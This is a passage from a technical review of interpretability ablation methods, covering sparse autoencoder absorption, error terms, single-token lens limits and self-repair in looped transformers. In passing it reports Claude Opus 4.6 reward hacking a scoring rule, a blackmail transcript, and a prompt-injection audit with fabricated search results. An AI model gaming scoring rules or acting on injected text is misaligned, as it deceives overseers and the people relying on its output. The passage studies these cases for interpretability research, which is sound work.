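Chanin and colleagues reproduced feature absorption in a toy setting with four known directions and an SAE with four features. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When a specific direction occurred only together with a more general one, the general feature switched off in exactly the cases where both were present, and the specific feature's decoder direction became the sum of the two. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

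"A is for Absorption" gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, which was asked for the first letters of words. One SAE feature detected words starting with "S" fairly well but had a coefficient of zero on "short". Another feature, which responded to variants of "short", was active instead. This second feature's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's cosine. But its coefficient was about five times the main feature's usual coefficient, so it added about as much of the "S" direction as the main feature usually does.

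Ablating the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than ablating any other feature. To test whether this happened because the model lost track of the word altogether, the experimenters projected the probe's direction out of the "short" feature and ablated what was left. The large effect disappeared, so the feature's small "S" component had been responsible for it.

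A researcher who deleted only the "starts with S" feature would have seen no change on "short" and might have concluded that the model doesn't use first-letter information for that word. Similarly, deleting a "soccer" feature could have no effect on the name of a famous player if a feature for that player had absorbed the soccer direction.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Wider SAEs had more of it, as did sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main features do not activate at all and a single other feature clearly dominates. It also can't cover Gemma's later layers, where ablations at the word itself have little effect because attention has already copied the letter information to the position where the model predicts the answer.

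Researchers have since found ways to reduce absorption. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) describes a training method that disrupts patterns of words occurring together, because absorption depends on one concept reliably accompanying another. The paper reports consistently less absorption in Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. Even with less absorption, researchers still have to check the particular concept they want to delete.

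### Structure in the error term

The error term would be fairly harmless if it were random noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether it is, using about 247,000 activations from each of several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Linear regressions on the original activation explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and mostly between 70% and 95% of the variance in its squared length.

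Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem to learn little of some large linear subspaces. If the model represents a concept in one of these subspaces, the SAE may have only a weak feature for it or none at all, and the concept will survive any ablation that adds the SAE's error term back.

Larger dictionaries help only partly. Engels and colleagues found that large and small SAEs had high error on mostly the same tokens. In the middle layers they studied, the part of the error that regression couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, with the number of active features held fixed. They suspect that this part isn't made up of linear features the SAE has yet to learn.

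The model uses what is in an SAE's reconstruction error. When the researchers added either part of this error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

Part of the error is shrinkage, since the reconstructions from the Gemma SAEs were about 10% shorter than the original activations. If every feature shrank equally, deleting all the features of a concept would leave about a tenth of the concept behind. But shrinkage can't explain most of the regression result, because the predicted error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the original activation.

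None of this shows how much of a particular concept is in the error term. A researcher can check that by training a probe on the error terms alone. If the probe can distinguish soccer texts from others, deleting every soccer feature in the dictionary leaves some soccer information behind.

### Good reconstruction with different features

Even if a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had no reconstruction error, that wouldn't determine what ablating one of its features removes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for the simplest case, in which every activation is a multiple of one unit vector v. Infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct such data perfectly, and the directions one uses can be almost perpendicular to those another uses.

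For example, take two unit vectors that lie 60° on either side of v. When both have the coefficient a, their components perpendicular to v cancel and their sum is av. Deleting one vector leaves half of the signal along v, plus a perpendicular component of length 0.87a that is no longer cancelled. The ablation has removed half of the concept and added an unrelated vector that is larger than the half it removed. As the angle from v approaches 90°, the unrelated vector grows without limit relative to the half removed.

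A penalty on the sum of the coefficients would discourage this solution, because two coefficients of size a add up to twice the coefficient of a single feature along v. The proof therefore shows that perfect reconstruction alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show that real dictionaries look like this.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested how much the choice of dictionary matters in models that process images. He trained five SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points and paired each sampled feature with its closest counterpart in every other SAE. He then ablated each feature in a pair separately and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from ablating the sampled feature.

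Across three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the counterparts, so the passes weren't accidental. But many ablations would have had a noticeably different effect if the SAE had been trained from another random seed. Some pairs may have failed because of splitting, where several features in the second SAE together match one in the first. It is an open question whether the rates are similar in language models.

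### Choosing which features to delete

Researchers also have to decide which of an SAE's thousands of features belong to the concept. Tiwari and colleagues compared several ways of choosing them. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual true-or-false questions incorrectly, and took a probe direction that separates true statements from false ones in the model's activations. They then ranked an SAE's 16,384 features by how closely each feature's decoder direction aligned with the probe, and separately by the gradient of the model's answer with respect to each feature's coefficient. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists.

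For the main comparison, they deleted 16 features at a time and counted how often the model's answer flipped between "True" and "False".

| How the 16 features were selected | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading, using both alignment and coefficient | 17.6% |
| High in both the alignment and gradient lists | 12.1% |
| Alignment with the probe alone | 6.1% |
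| Gradient alone | 5.4% |
| At random | 0.8% |

In a separate comparison, projecting out the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers. The features that aligned best with the probe made up 13.9% of the activation's length, and the features high in both lists made up 5.7%. Deleting the first group had only half the effect of deleting the second, so the size of the deletion doesn't explain the difference.

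Deleting more features didn't always have a larger effect. As Tiwari and colleagues deleted more of the features that ranked high in both lists, the flip rate rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126. The last 30 deletions pushed the answer in the opposite direction. Testing only the full set would have shown about a third of the peak effect.

The deleted features supported the answer "True", which is a narrower role than representing truthfulness or deception. In a test on 800 statements, deleting them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, and it didn't become more honest. The study covers one model, one layer and one SAE. On held-out statements, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for features ranked highly in both lists against 8.5% for those ranked highly only by the probe.

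*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) found gradients very useful in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as recalling capitals and doing arithmetic. This seems to conflict with the poor result for gradients in Tiwari and colleagues' study, but the two studies used gradients differently. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by the gradient alone, which measures how much the answer would change per unit of coefficient. Guo and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the change in coefficient that the ablation would make. Ranking by gradient alone puts a feature with a gradient of 5 and a coefficient of zero above one with a gradient of 0.5 and a coefficient of 10, even though deleting the first does nothing and deleting the second matters far more.

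Guo and colleagues compared this product, which they call attribution, with a prediction based on how the feature's readings vary with the answer across prompts. For ablations of single features that had any effect, attribution predicted the correct sign in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the other method did so in 17–35%. The second method could score worse than guessing because a prediction of zero counted as wrong and the method looked only at the last token. For about a third of the selected features in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, it predicted almost no change where attribution predicted a change, mostly because the feature was never active on that token.

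In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the feature that ranked first by statistical association barely changed this probability. Deleting the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The researchers picked this example after the main analysis, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

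In a comparison added later, sets of up to ten features chosen by attribution had larger effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights, for every model and task. Attribution is therefore useful for finding features that matter. But it selects features for their effect on the answer, so a large effect is not evidence that they represent a particular concept.

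The study's framework covers replacing a coefficient with either zero or a mean. Zero is usually the more typical value for an SAE feature, unlike for an ordinary direction. If a feature has a coefficient of 10 on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere, its mean is 0.1. Replacing the coefficient with the mean adds a small amount of the feature to the 99% of tokens where it was absent.

### Deleting features from a probe instead of the model

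In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes on SAE features to predict whether an AI agent needs to call an external tool, such as a financial database, at its next step. Deleting the top ten features flipped 4 of 10 decisions in GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, while deleting the top 200 flipped only 1 of 10 in Google's Gemma 3 27B. This experiment resembles an ablation of a model but is not one.

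These decisions came from the probe. The experimenters zeroed features in the probe's input and reran the probe, but they never ran the language model on the edited activations. They say that the result concerns the monitor and doesn't establish what causes the model's own tool calls.

It is also weak evidence for their suggestion that the signal is concentrated in GPT-OSS and spread out in Gemma. If five flips fell at random among the twenty steps, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur about 30% of the time. The probes also differed. The GPT-OSS probe used 200 features and a training penalty that favours a few large weights, while the Gemma probe used 2,000 and a penalty that tends to share weight among correlated features. Even if both models stored the information the same way, the Gemma probe would probably have depended less on any ten of its features.

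### Separating one concept from another

Changing a feature that responds only to soccer may still affect other things. Mueller and colleagues tested this in Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, using their sentences with known properties. For each value of a property, such as past tense or positive sentiment, they found the feature that correlated best with that value. They set the feature's coefficient to five times its maximum and added the error term back. They then used probes on the final layer to measure how much every property had changed.

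The selectivity score is the effect on the intended value divided by the sum of the effects on all values of the other properties. For three types of SAE, the average score was between 0.25 and 0.84, so the combined side effects were typically larger than the intended effect, although the best feature scored 1.29. However, the sum covers seven to nine other values. With eight, a score of 0.25 means that the average side effect is half as large as the intended effect.

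When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate results, so these side effects didn't come from features interfering with each other. Each feature had side effects of its own, even though it had seemed to respond to a single property. Mueller and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding by Arad and colleagues that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output.

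The experiment amplified features far beyond their normal range. An ablation only removes a feature's existing activation, so its side effects could be smaller or of a different kind. But the result shows that even if a feature responds to only one concept, removing it may affect others. After removing a soccer feature, a researcher needs to test whether the model's handling of rugby, and of subjects unrelated to sport, has changed.

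### What an incomplete dictionary can still establish

SAE ablations can show how removing a feature affects a model's behaviour, even though the dictionary is incomplete. When a researcher deletes a feature and adds the error term back, the edited activation differs from the original only by f_i d_i, the feature's activation times its decoder direction. If the model's behaviour changes, the subtraction caused the change. The model may also use information that the dictionary misses, but that doesn't invalidate the observed effect.

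*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* ablates features that seem to support learning from examples in the prompt, using three types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) and four tasks. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of SAE type and task. On PrOntoQA, a test of logical reasoning, accuracy was 71.3% after ablating 78 selected features from one SAE, compared with 94.4% after ablating random features. The gap was much smaller on another task, where accuracy was 95.7% after ablating five selected features and 98.3% for the random control.

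Random features are often too weak a control. Most SAE features are inactive on most tokens, so deleting a random handful may remove almost nothing. Tiwari and colleagues found that their random deletions left the model's output probabilities practically unchanged. A stricter control would delete unrelated features that are active on the same tokens and make up at least as much of the activation as the features being tested. Tiwari and colleagues' probe-aligned features come close to this, since deleting them removed more of the activation than deleting the features high in both lists, but had less effect.

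Even with a good control, the ablation shows only that the deleted vector matters. To attribute the effect to soccer, a researcher could remove the soccer component from the feature's decoder direction and ablate what remains, as Chanin and colleagues did with "short". If the effect disappears, the soccer component was responsible, and restoring only that component after a full ablation should bring the behaviour back. If the effect stays the same, the feature was affecting the model through something else, whatever its label.

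A researcher could also repeat the experiment with an SAE trained from a different random seed, ablating several features if together they correspond to one in the original SAE. If the behaviour changes in the same way, the result probably reflects the model rather than one particular SAE.

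## What is missed when every concept must be a single token?

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from a model's activations, so an entry can stand for anything that recurs in them. The Jacobian lens takes its dictionary from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Each of its directions is labeled with a token, so researchers don't have to work out what thousands of unnamed features mean. But with the lens, researchers can only look for, swap or delete concepts that have a single token.

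### How a tokenizer fixes the list

Engineers usually build a tokenizer before training the model by collecting character strings that occur often in a large body of text. Common words get a token each, and rarer words are split into pieces that may not mean anything. "Waxwing", a kind of bird, can become "w", "ax" and "wing". A lens for a model with this tokenizer has a vector for "ax" but none for the bird.

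*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the example of "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions for an AI system in text the system will process, such as a web page. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, the auditor returned fabricated search results about Anthropic, and the strongest lens readings included "fake", "fraud", "prompt" and "injection". Someone who knows the term can combine the last two, but the lens has no vector for the pair. Deleting both vectors could affect how the model handles ordinary prompts and vaccinations, and it would leave in place any separate direction the model uses for the attack.

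Numbers have the same problem. In the commentaries by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda notes that many models split numbers into single digits. If such a model computes 22 on the way to an answer, he thinks it probably has a direction for twenty-two. But the lens has no vector for 22, only one for "2", which 12 and 2,000 share. Nanda tried and failed to reproduce Anthropic's arithmetic results in Qwen 3.6 27B, and he suggests experimenter error or a weaker model as the reason. If Qwen splits numbers into digits, that could also explain the failure.

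Vocabularies also differ between models. Nanda and his co-workers could steer against Chinese tokens for "what does it mean" because Qwen's vocabulary has many Chinese tokens, which pack more meaning into each character than English ones. Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have similar representations that single-token vectors can't capture. A lens ablation could therefore give different results in two models that represent ambiguity in the same way, because only one has a token for it.

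### Words that models handle whole

Splitting a word into tokens matters more because models seem to handle many words as units. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, which examines attention heads that copy text in four open-weight models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The induction heads described earlier copy one token at a time. To find heads that copy whole words, the researchers wrote prompts in which a run of random tokens followed by a word like "waxwing" appears twice, but the second appearance stops after "w".

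They recorded each head's output just before this final "w" and inserted it into a run where random tokens had replaced the first occurrence. A head that copies only the next token would pass on "w", which is already in the prompt. Some heads, which Feucht and colleagues call concept induction heads, also made the following piece, "ax", more likely. When the test used random tokens instead of a real word, the largest such effect was at least three times smaller. Concept induction heads tend to attend to the last piece of a word, so when a model is about to copy "windowpane", they attend to "ane".

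The researchers then ablated the heads by replacing their outputs with averages over random documents. In Llama 2 7B, ablating concept induction heads lowered accuracy at translating words and giving synonyms or antonyms, but didn't affect verbatim copying. Ablating token induction heads stopped the model from copying nonsense, but it could still translate. With 32 of those heads ablated, it paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have copied exactly. The pattern was less clear for token induction heads in Pythia 6.9B, and the separation between the two kinds of head was weaker for single-token words.

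*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), by Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, reports that at a word's last token, information about the word's individual tokens fades quickly in the early layers. A researcher who deletes directions for "w", "ax" and "wing" in the middle layers may therefore find little there to delete, while the representation of the bird remains. The lens can still pick up the first token, because a model about to name the bird has to start with "w", but many other words start with "w" too.

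*Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) instead represents a multi-token word by the ordered list of its tokens' vectors, and a concept by an average over the lists for words that share it. This keeps the order of the tokens, which a sum of their vectors would lose. It also means a concept no longer corresponds to one direction that a researcher could project out.

### Building lens vectors for longer words

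The Jacobian lens is hard to extend to "photosynthesis", because the probability of the full word depends on the model first producing "phot" and then each later piece. Anthropic's researchers tried a substitute, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. They ran the model on these passages and averaged its activations at the last position. If μ_w is the average for word w, μ is the average for the other words, and Σ is the covariance of the activations, the template vector is

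t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

The small term λI keeps the inverse stable.

A mathematical result called Stein's lemma explains why this might resemble a lens vector. Let g(x) be the probability that the model says w next when its activation is x. The lens roughly measures the average gradient of g, which points in the direction that makes w more likely. If the activations have a Gaussian distribution, then

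E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹E[g(x)(x − μ)]

The expectation on the right averages each activation's difference from the mean, weighted by the probability of w. That makes it proportional to μ_w − μ, so the average gradient points the same way as the template vector. In real models the activations aren't Gaussian, and the next word depends on more than one activation, so the match is only approximate.

The template lens worked on several words that the ordinary lens had missed. In a transcript about blackmail, the ordinary lens gave "black" and "ext", while the template lens gave "blackmail". In another test, the model answered "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping the template vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but swapping the ordinary lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" did not.

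The researchers also tested prompts with a hidden intermediate step whose name was one to four tokens long. They took readings on 126 prompts and made 112 swaps, 59 of them with multi-token words. The ordinary lens and the template lens performed similarly on single-token words, but the ordinary lens did much worse as the words got longer, and averaging its readings over a word's tokens didn't help. The template lens did about equally well at every length.

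In the study's main test of reasoning, swapping an intermediate step led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the corresponding new answer in 70% of trials. Every intermediate step in that test had a single-token name, and the rate could be much lower for concepts without one, such as photosynthesis.

The template lens also has problems. In early layers it sometimes gives the final answer instead of the intermediate step. Deleting the answer's vector there could remove clues that the model hasn't yet turned into an answer. In the final layer, the lens's top ten readings included the model's next word only 67% of the time. A few words kept appearing in unrelated transcripts, and the researchers filtered them out. Adding a word takes a few hundred runs of the model, and researchers have to choose the words in advance.

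The formula for a template vector has the same form as the one for the reading direction g in LEACE, apart from λI and a rescaling. Projecting out a reading direction can leave a concept available to other parts of the model, as the example with soccer and formality showed, so ablating a template vector may do the same. Anthropic's researchers tested template vectors by reading and swapping them, which doesn't show how much of a concept would be removed by deleting one.

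### Concepts spread over many tokens

Some concepts have no short name, or have dozens of partial ones. Anthropic's researchers expect the lens to spread some abstract concepts over many tokens, even if the model represents each with a single direction.

Suppose a concept is a unit vector u with equal components along 20 perpendicular token directions, so each direction contributes 1/20 of the squared length. One of Anthropic's ablations projects out the ten lens vectors with the strongest readings at each token position. If all ten are among these 20 directions, the ablation removes half of the squared length, and the component along u falls from 1 to 0.5. If the concept were spread evenly over 100 directions, 90% would remain by either measure.

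The ablation can also miss a spread-out concept entirely. Suppose the activation contains ten other concepts, each along its own token direction with a reading of 0.3. The ablation selects these ten directions because 0.3 is larger than the spread-out concept's readings of 0.22. It then removes none of the spread-out concept, even though that concept's total length is more than three times that of any of the others.

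Real token directions can overlap, which makes the ablation more effective. If every pair of the 20 directions has a cosine of 0.1, jointly projecting out ten of them leaves 24% of the concept's squared length. At a cosine of 0.3, it leaves 9%. Repeating the ablation in the next layer could remove some of the remaining directions, unless that layer also restores the ones already removed.

An experiment with word lists suggests that models spread some concepts in this way. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude lists of 80 words and recorded which of those words ranked among the 25 strongest lens readings in at least one of the layers they examined. After Claude had read only "shark", the readings included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When all the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including words the model had not yet reached. When the words were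 unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at a time. The researchers conclude that the model represented the shared category through its members' vectors. If so, deleting ten animal names would leave dozens of others that still indicate the category.

The study estimates that about 25 lens vectors are active at once, but Dehaene and Naccache point out that several may describe the same object or scene, so the number of separate ideas is probably smaller. A sparse autoencoder feature for numerical limits shows one source of this redundancy. Its strongest lens tokens are "limits", "Limit", "lím" and "limit", and deleting any one of them could leave the other three.

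Another experiment suggests that some autoencoder features are closer to the model's own directions than single-token lens vectors are. To measure how strongly the next MLP block amplifies a direction, Anthropic's researchers fed the direction in alone and compared the size of the output with the median for random directions. In the middle layers, amplification of lens vectors rose to about ten times the random level. The researchers then ranked autoencoder features by how sharply their lens readings peak on a few tokens. About a third of the way through the model, where lens readings first become meaningful, the MLP blocks amplified the most sharply peaked 1% of features more than they amplified the lens vectors.

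The researchers suggest that the features do better because they aren't restricted to single tokens. But noise in the lens's averages could produce the same gap, even for concepts that do have a single token. Selection may also contribute, since the researchers compared the most sharply peaked 1% of features with lens vectors that they hadn't selected this way.

Most features don't peak on any small set of tokens. In any layer, at most about 15% of the dictionary passed the researchers' threshold for such a peak, after they excluded features that mainly promote the next token. The features with very flat readings included one for the loop variable in a countdown loop and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. Their top lens tokens were unrelated to their apparent meaning, so a researcher couldn't use those tokens to find or delete them.

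Reward hacking, which means satisfying a scoring rule while ignoring what it was meant to measure, may also be hard to identify from single tokens. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number but shown a scoring rule that rewarded even ones, and it answered 42. Anthropic's researchers had an AI investigator assess three claims about what the model was representing. The investigator scored 4.5 out of 10 with lens readings, which included "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", and 10 with a method that describes activations in sentences. Nanda suggests that "reward" alone may be too ambiguous. But the researchers based the correct answers on findings from the sentence method, which gave that method an advantage.

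How much the missing structure matters for reasoning is a separate question. For 90 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such as China, Anthropic's researchers estimated a direction for the step without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same step and subtracting the average over all steps. A sum of 25 lens vectors typically captured only 10–15% of this direction's variance.

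| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The single lens vector for the step | 60% |
| The sum of 25 lens vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the step's lens readings held fixed | 6% |

In these trials, the lens vector for a single token worked as well as the sum of 25, and the remainder acted mostly through later lens readings, as in the experiment on naming a chosen item. This is good evidence that single-token vectors can be enough for a concept like China, but it is little evidence about concepts that have no such vector.

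### Numbers, days and other concepts with several dimensions

Anthropic's researchers also tested whether the same lens vector works across many questions. They used sixteen question templates, four each for countries, months, animals and number words. For France, the questions were about its capital, language, continent and so on. Swapping France for China should change all the answers to those for China. Each template had 12 swaps, for a total of 192.

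The swap put the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. Month swaps fell in between, and animal swaps rarely worked. In most failures, the model still gave the correct answer to the original question, though the expected new answer often appeared lower in its ranking. Swaps worked best when the original activation was well aligned with the concept's lens vector, and number words had the weakest alignment.

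*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers two explanations for number words. The model may do calculations with small integers outside the J-space, which is the set of activations that a small sum of lens vectors can express. Or it may have suitable representations of integers that don't line up with the lens vectors for number tokens. Either way, deleting the vector for "seven" could leave the model's arithmetic with seven largely intact. Researchers could estimate number directions without the lens and repeat the swaps. If those swaps worked, they would suggest that numbers do have directions that can be swapped, but that the token vectors don't capture them well.

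Swapping number vectors changes the model's answers in some tasks. When the researchers asked for the number of characters in a line, the model answered 46. After they replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties, it answered 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, the same swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". But when the model only had to continue the text and break the line in the right place, number tokens were almost absent from the lens readings, and the swap had no effect. The results were similar across 11 passages. The model evidently had the count in a form that these vectors didn't capture.

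Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had described such a form in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines. They found that the average activations for different character counts lie along a curve in a subspace of about six dimensions, with similar counts close together. Deleting this subspace mainly made the model worse at predicting line breaks. Replacing an activation's coordinates there with those for another count changed where the model predicted a break. Sonnet 4.5 may store its count differently, but the earlier result shows how a swap between number tokens could miss a count that the model uses.

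Concepts other than counts also seem to need several dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues report that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that the models use these circles to answer questions like which day comes two days after Monday.

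An ablation of one day can therefore go wrong in two ways. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), and a researcher projects out Monday's direction. Only the second coordinate is left:

| Day | Second coordinate |
|---|---|
| Monday | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.97 |
| Sunday | −0.78 |

Every day now has a zero component along Monday's direction, but the seven days still have different coordinates, so a later layer could tell all seven apart. If the researcher also projects out Tuesday's direction, they remove the whole plane, including the five days they meant to keep. A swap avoids this because it can move an activation from Monday's point to Tuesday's without destroying the circle. Successful swaps therefore don't show that deleting the same vectors would remove one concept and leave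 the others alone.

Even when a concept has its own token, the model may represent the concept differently when using it. Anthropic's researchers trained probes for properties such as past tense and removed the probes' lens components. Asking the model to imagine that a sentence was in the past tense strengthened the lens reading for "past" but barely changed the probe's reading. A sentence actually in the past tense raised the probe's reading by about six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens ranking. Deleting the vector for "past" could therefore remove the name of the tense without affecting how the model forms verbs.

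### Which concept goes with which

Even a lens with a vector for every concept would produce only a list of concepts. Readings of "spider", "legs" and "eight" don't show whether the spider has eight legs or there are eight spiders. Anthropic's researchers think the model may add relations or roles that a list can't show. Philosophers and cognitive scientists call this linking of concepts "binding".

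An ablation can remove the items on the list and leave the binding intact. Suppose a model uses four coordinates. The first two encode whether the spider or the ant is biting, and the last two encode which is being bitten. Because the lens averages over many contexts, its vector for "spider" might mix the two roles equally, giving (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2. The vector for "ant" would then be (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2.

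| Sentence | Activation | After deleting "spider" and "ant" |
|---|---|---|
| The spider bites the ant | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) |
| The ant bites the spider | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |

Before the ablation, both sentences have a reading of 0.71 for each animal, so the lens can't distinguish them. Afterwards, all the readings are zero, but the two activations are exactly as far apart as before. That difference could still be used in a later layer to compute which animal did the biting. The numbers are invented, and real models may handle binding quite differently. But the example shows that a lens reading of zero doesn't mean the ablation has removed everything the model represents about spiders.

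Some evidence suggests that roles affect how models store information. Anthropic's researchers cite work by Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that a model can represent the same name or trait in different formats, depending on whether it belongs to the person the text is discussing now or to one discussed earlier. When asked directly, the model could report only the information stored in the format for the current person. If a researcher finds and deletes only that format, the other may still influence the model.

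Longer phrases can express some relations. Anthropic's researchers built a second extension, the oracle lens, which finds phrases without a preset list. They trained one model to turn any phrase into a template vector and another, using reinforcement learning, to propose phrases whose vectors add up to a close approximation of a given activation. In tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance in activations, after these were rescaled to have equal variance in all directions.

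In the blackmail transcript, the oracle lens produced phrases including "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and". These give much more information about who might do what to whom than "black" does. At most positions, though, the phrases just predict the next few words, and the method requires training two extra models. The results consist of reconstruction scores and example readings, with no interventions, so it is still unknown whether deleting such a phrase's vector would remove the relation it describes or only weaken the concepts it mentions.

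## What does it show when removal changes nothing?

Suppose a researcher deletes a model's soccer direction and the model still answers "Soccer". The model may not have needed the concept, but there are several other possible explanations, and each needs its own check.

| Explanation | What happened | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The removal was incomplete | Enough of the soccer signal survived for later layers to read | Train a new probe on the edited activations, or delete more directions |
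| A second copy did the work | The same information was also at another token position or in another format | Delete both copies at once |
| Later layers rebuilt the concept | The signal disappeared and then came back | Measure the concept above the edited layer, and repeat the deletion at every layer |
| The test was too weak | Behaviour changed, but too little or too rarely to notice | Measure probabilities, run more trials, and confirm that the test can detect a deletion that should matter |
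| The model doesn't use the concept for this task | Nothing relevant was lost | Rule out the other four |

A new probe trained on the edited vector can distinguish an incomplete removal from a second copy elsewhere. If soccer information survived in that vector, the probe may find it. If the surviving copy is at another token position, the probe finds nothing, even though attention can still retrieve the copy.

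Deleting redundant copies of a concept one at a time doesn't show whether the model uses them. Suppose two copies each contribute 4 to a soccer signal, and a later layer names the sport whenever the total exceeds 3. Deleting either copy leaves 4, so the model still names the sport and each experiment gives a null result. The model fails to name the sport only when both copies are deleted and the total falls to zero.

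Removing a component can seem to change little if the test measures behavior that barely depends on it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best relay lens vectors between token positions. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads. In another test, they inserted a concept into the activations and asked the model what thought it detected. Switching off the same heads lowered the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads didn't lower it.

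Ablation can also leave a score unchanged because the model was already doing badly. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) asked a small model, Huginn, to name an author who wrote in the language of a passage. It got 0 of 8 right with no intervention, so no ablation could have lowered its score.

### Self-repair

Self-repair happens when later parts of a model make up for what an ablation removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another layer to compensate. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads and found that the repair was usually partial, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overshot the original effect.

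Some self-repair needs no backup mechanism. Before a transformer converts its final vector into token scores, it rescales the vector to a roughly standard length. Suppose the vector is (3, 4) and the score for "Soccer" is the sum of the rescaled coordinates. Rescaled to length 1, the vector becomes (0.6, 0.8), which gives a score of 1.4. Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, 4), which the model rescales to (0, 1), for a score of 1.0. If the model had still divided by 5, as it did before the deletion, the score would have been 0.8. Rescaling therefore restores a third of the loss, although no other part of the model behaves differently.

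Later layers may also compute the concept again from the prompt, whether or not it was ablated earlier. A researcher can distinguish this from a response to the damage by comparing what the later layers write with and without the ablation. If they write the same soccer signal in both runs, they supply it either way, but if they write more of it after the ablation, they are compensating.

### Rebuilding in looped transformers

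Looped transformers make this kind of repetition easy to study, because they run the same layers several times before producing a token. Wang and Reid studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times. Its developers trained it to predict the next token from the vector at the end of every loop, so each loop passes on something close to an answer.

Wang and Reid built a Jacobian lens for each loop and deleted the direction for the concept each question was about. They then counted how many of the model's previously correct answers stayed correct.

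| What they deleted | Loops | Correct answers that survived |
|---|---|---|
| The concept's direction | 2, 3 and 4 | 71% |
| The concept's direction | 2 only | 42 of 42 |
| The ten lens directions that best reconstructed each activation | 2 only | 6 of 42 |

Deleting an unrelated word's direction never changed an answer. Deleting ten directions for random tokens left 87–97% of answers intact across the three models in the study.

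Wang and Reid conclude that the later loops can restore one deleted direction but not ten. This would explain why deleting one direction did nothing in loop 2 but had an effect when they repeated it in every later loop. However, deleting ten directions could also have removed other parts of the question, such as whether it asked for a country's capital or its language. And if neighbouring directions in loop 2 still carried the concept, the single deletion didn't fully remove it, so the later loops had nothing to restore. The random control doesn't settle this, because ten random token directions probably carry much less of the activation than the ten that reconstruct it best.

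Better evidence of rebuilding comes from their swaps, which replaced one concept with another in 192 trials. The answer changed to match the new concept in 38% of trials when they held the swap in place through loops 2, 3 and 4, but in only 21% when they made it in loop 2 alone. In the loop-2 trials that failed, the edit worked at first, but later loops undid it. The new answer had a median rank of 7 among the model's predictions at the end of loop 2. By the end of loop 4, its median rank had fallen to 44, and the original answer was back in first place.

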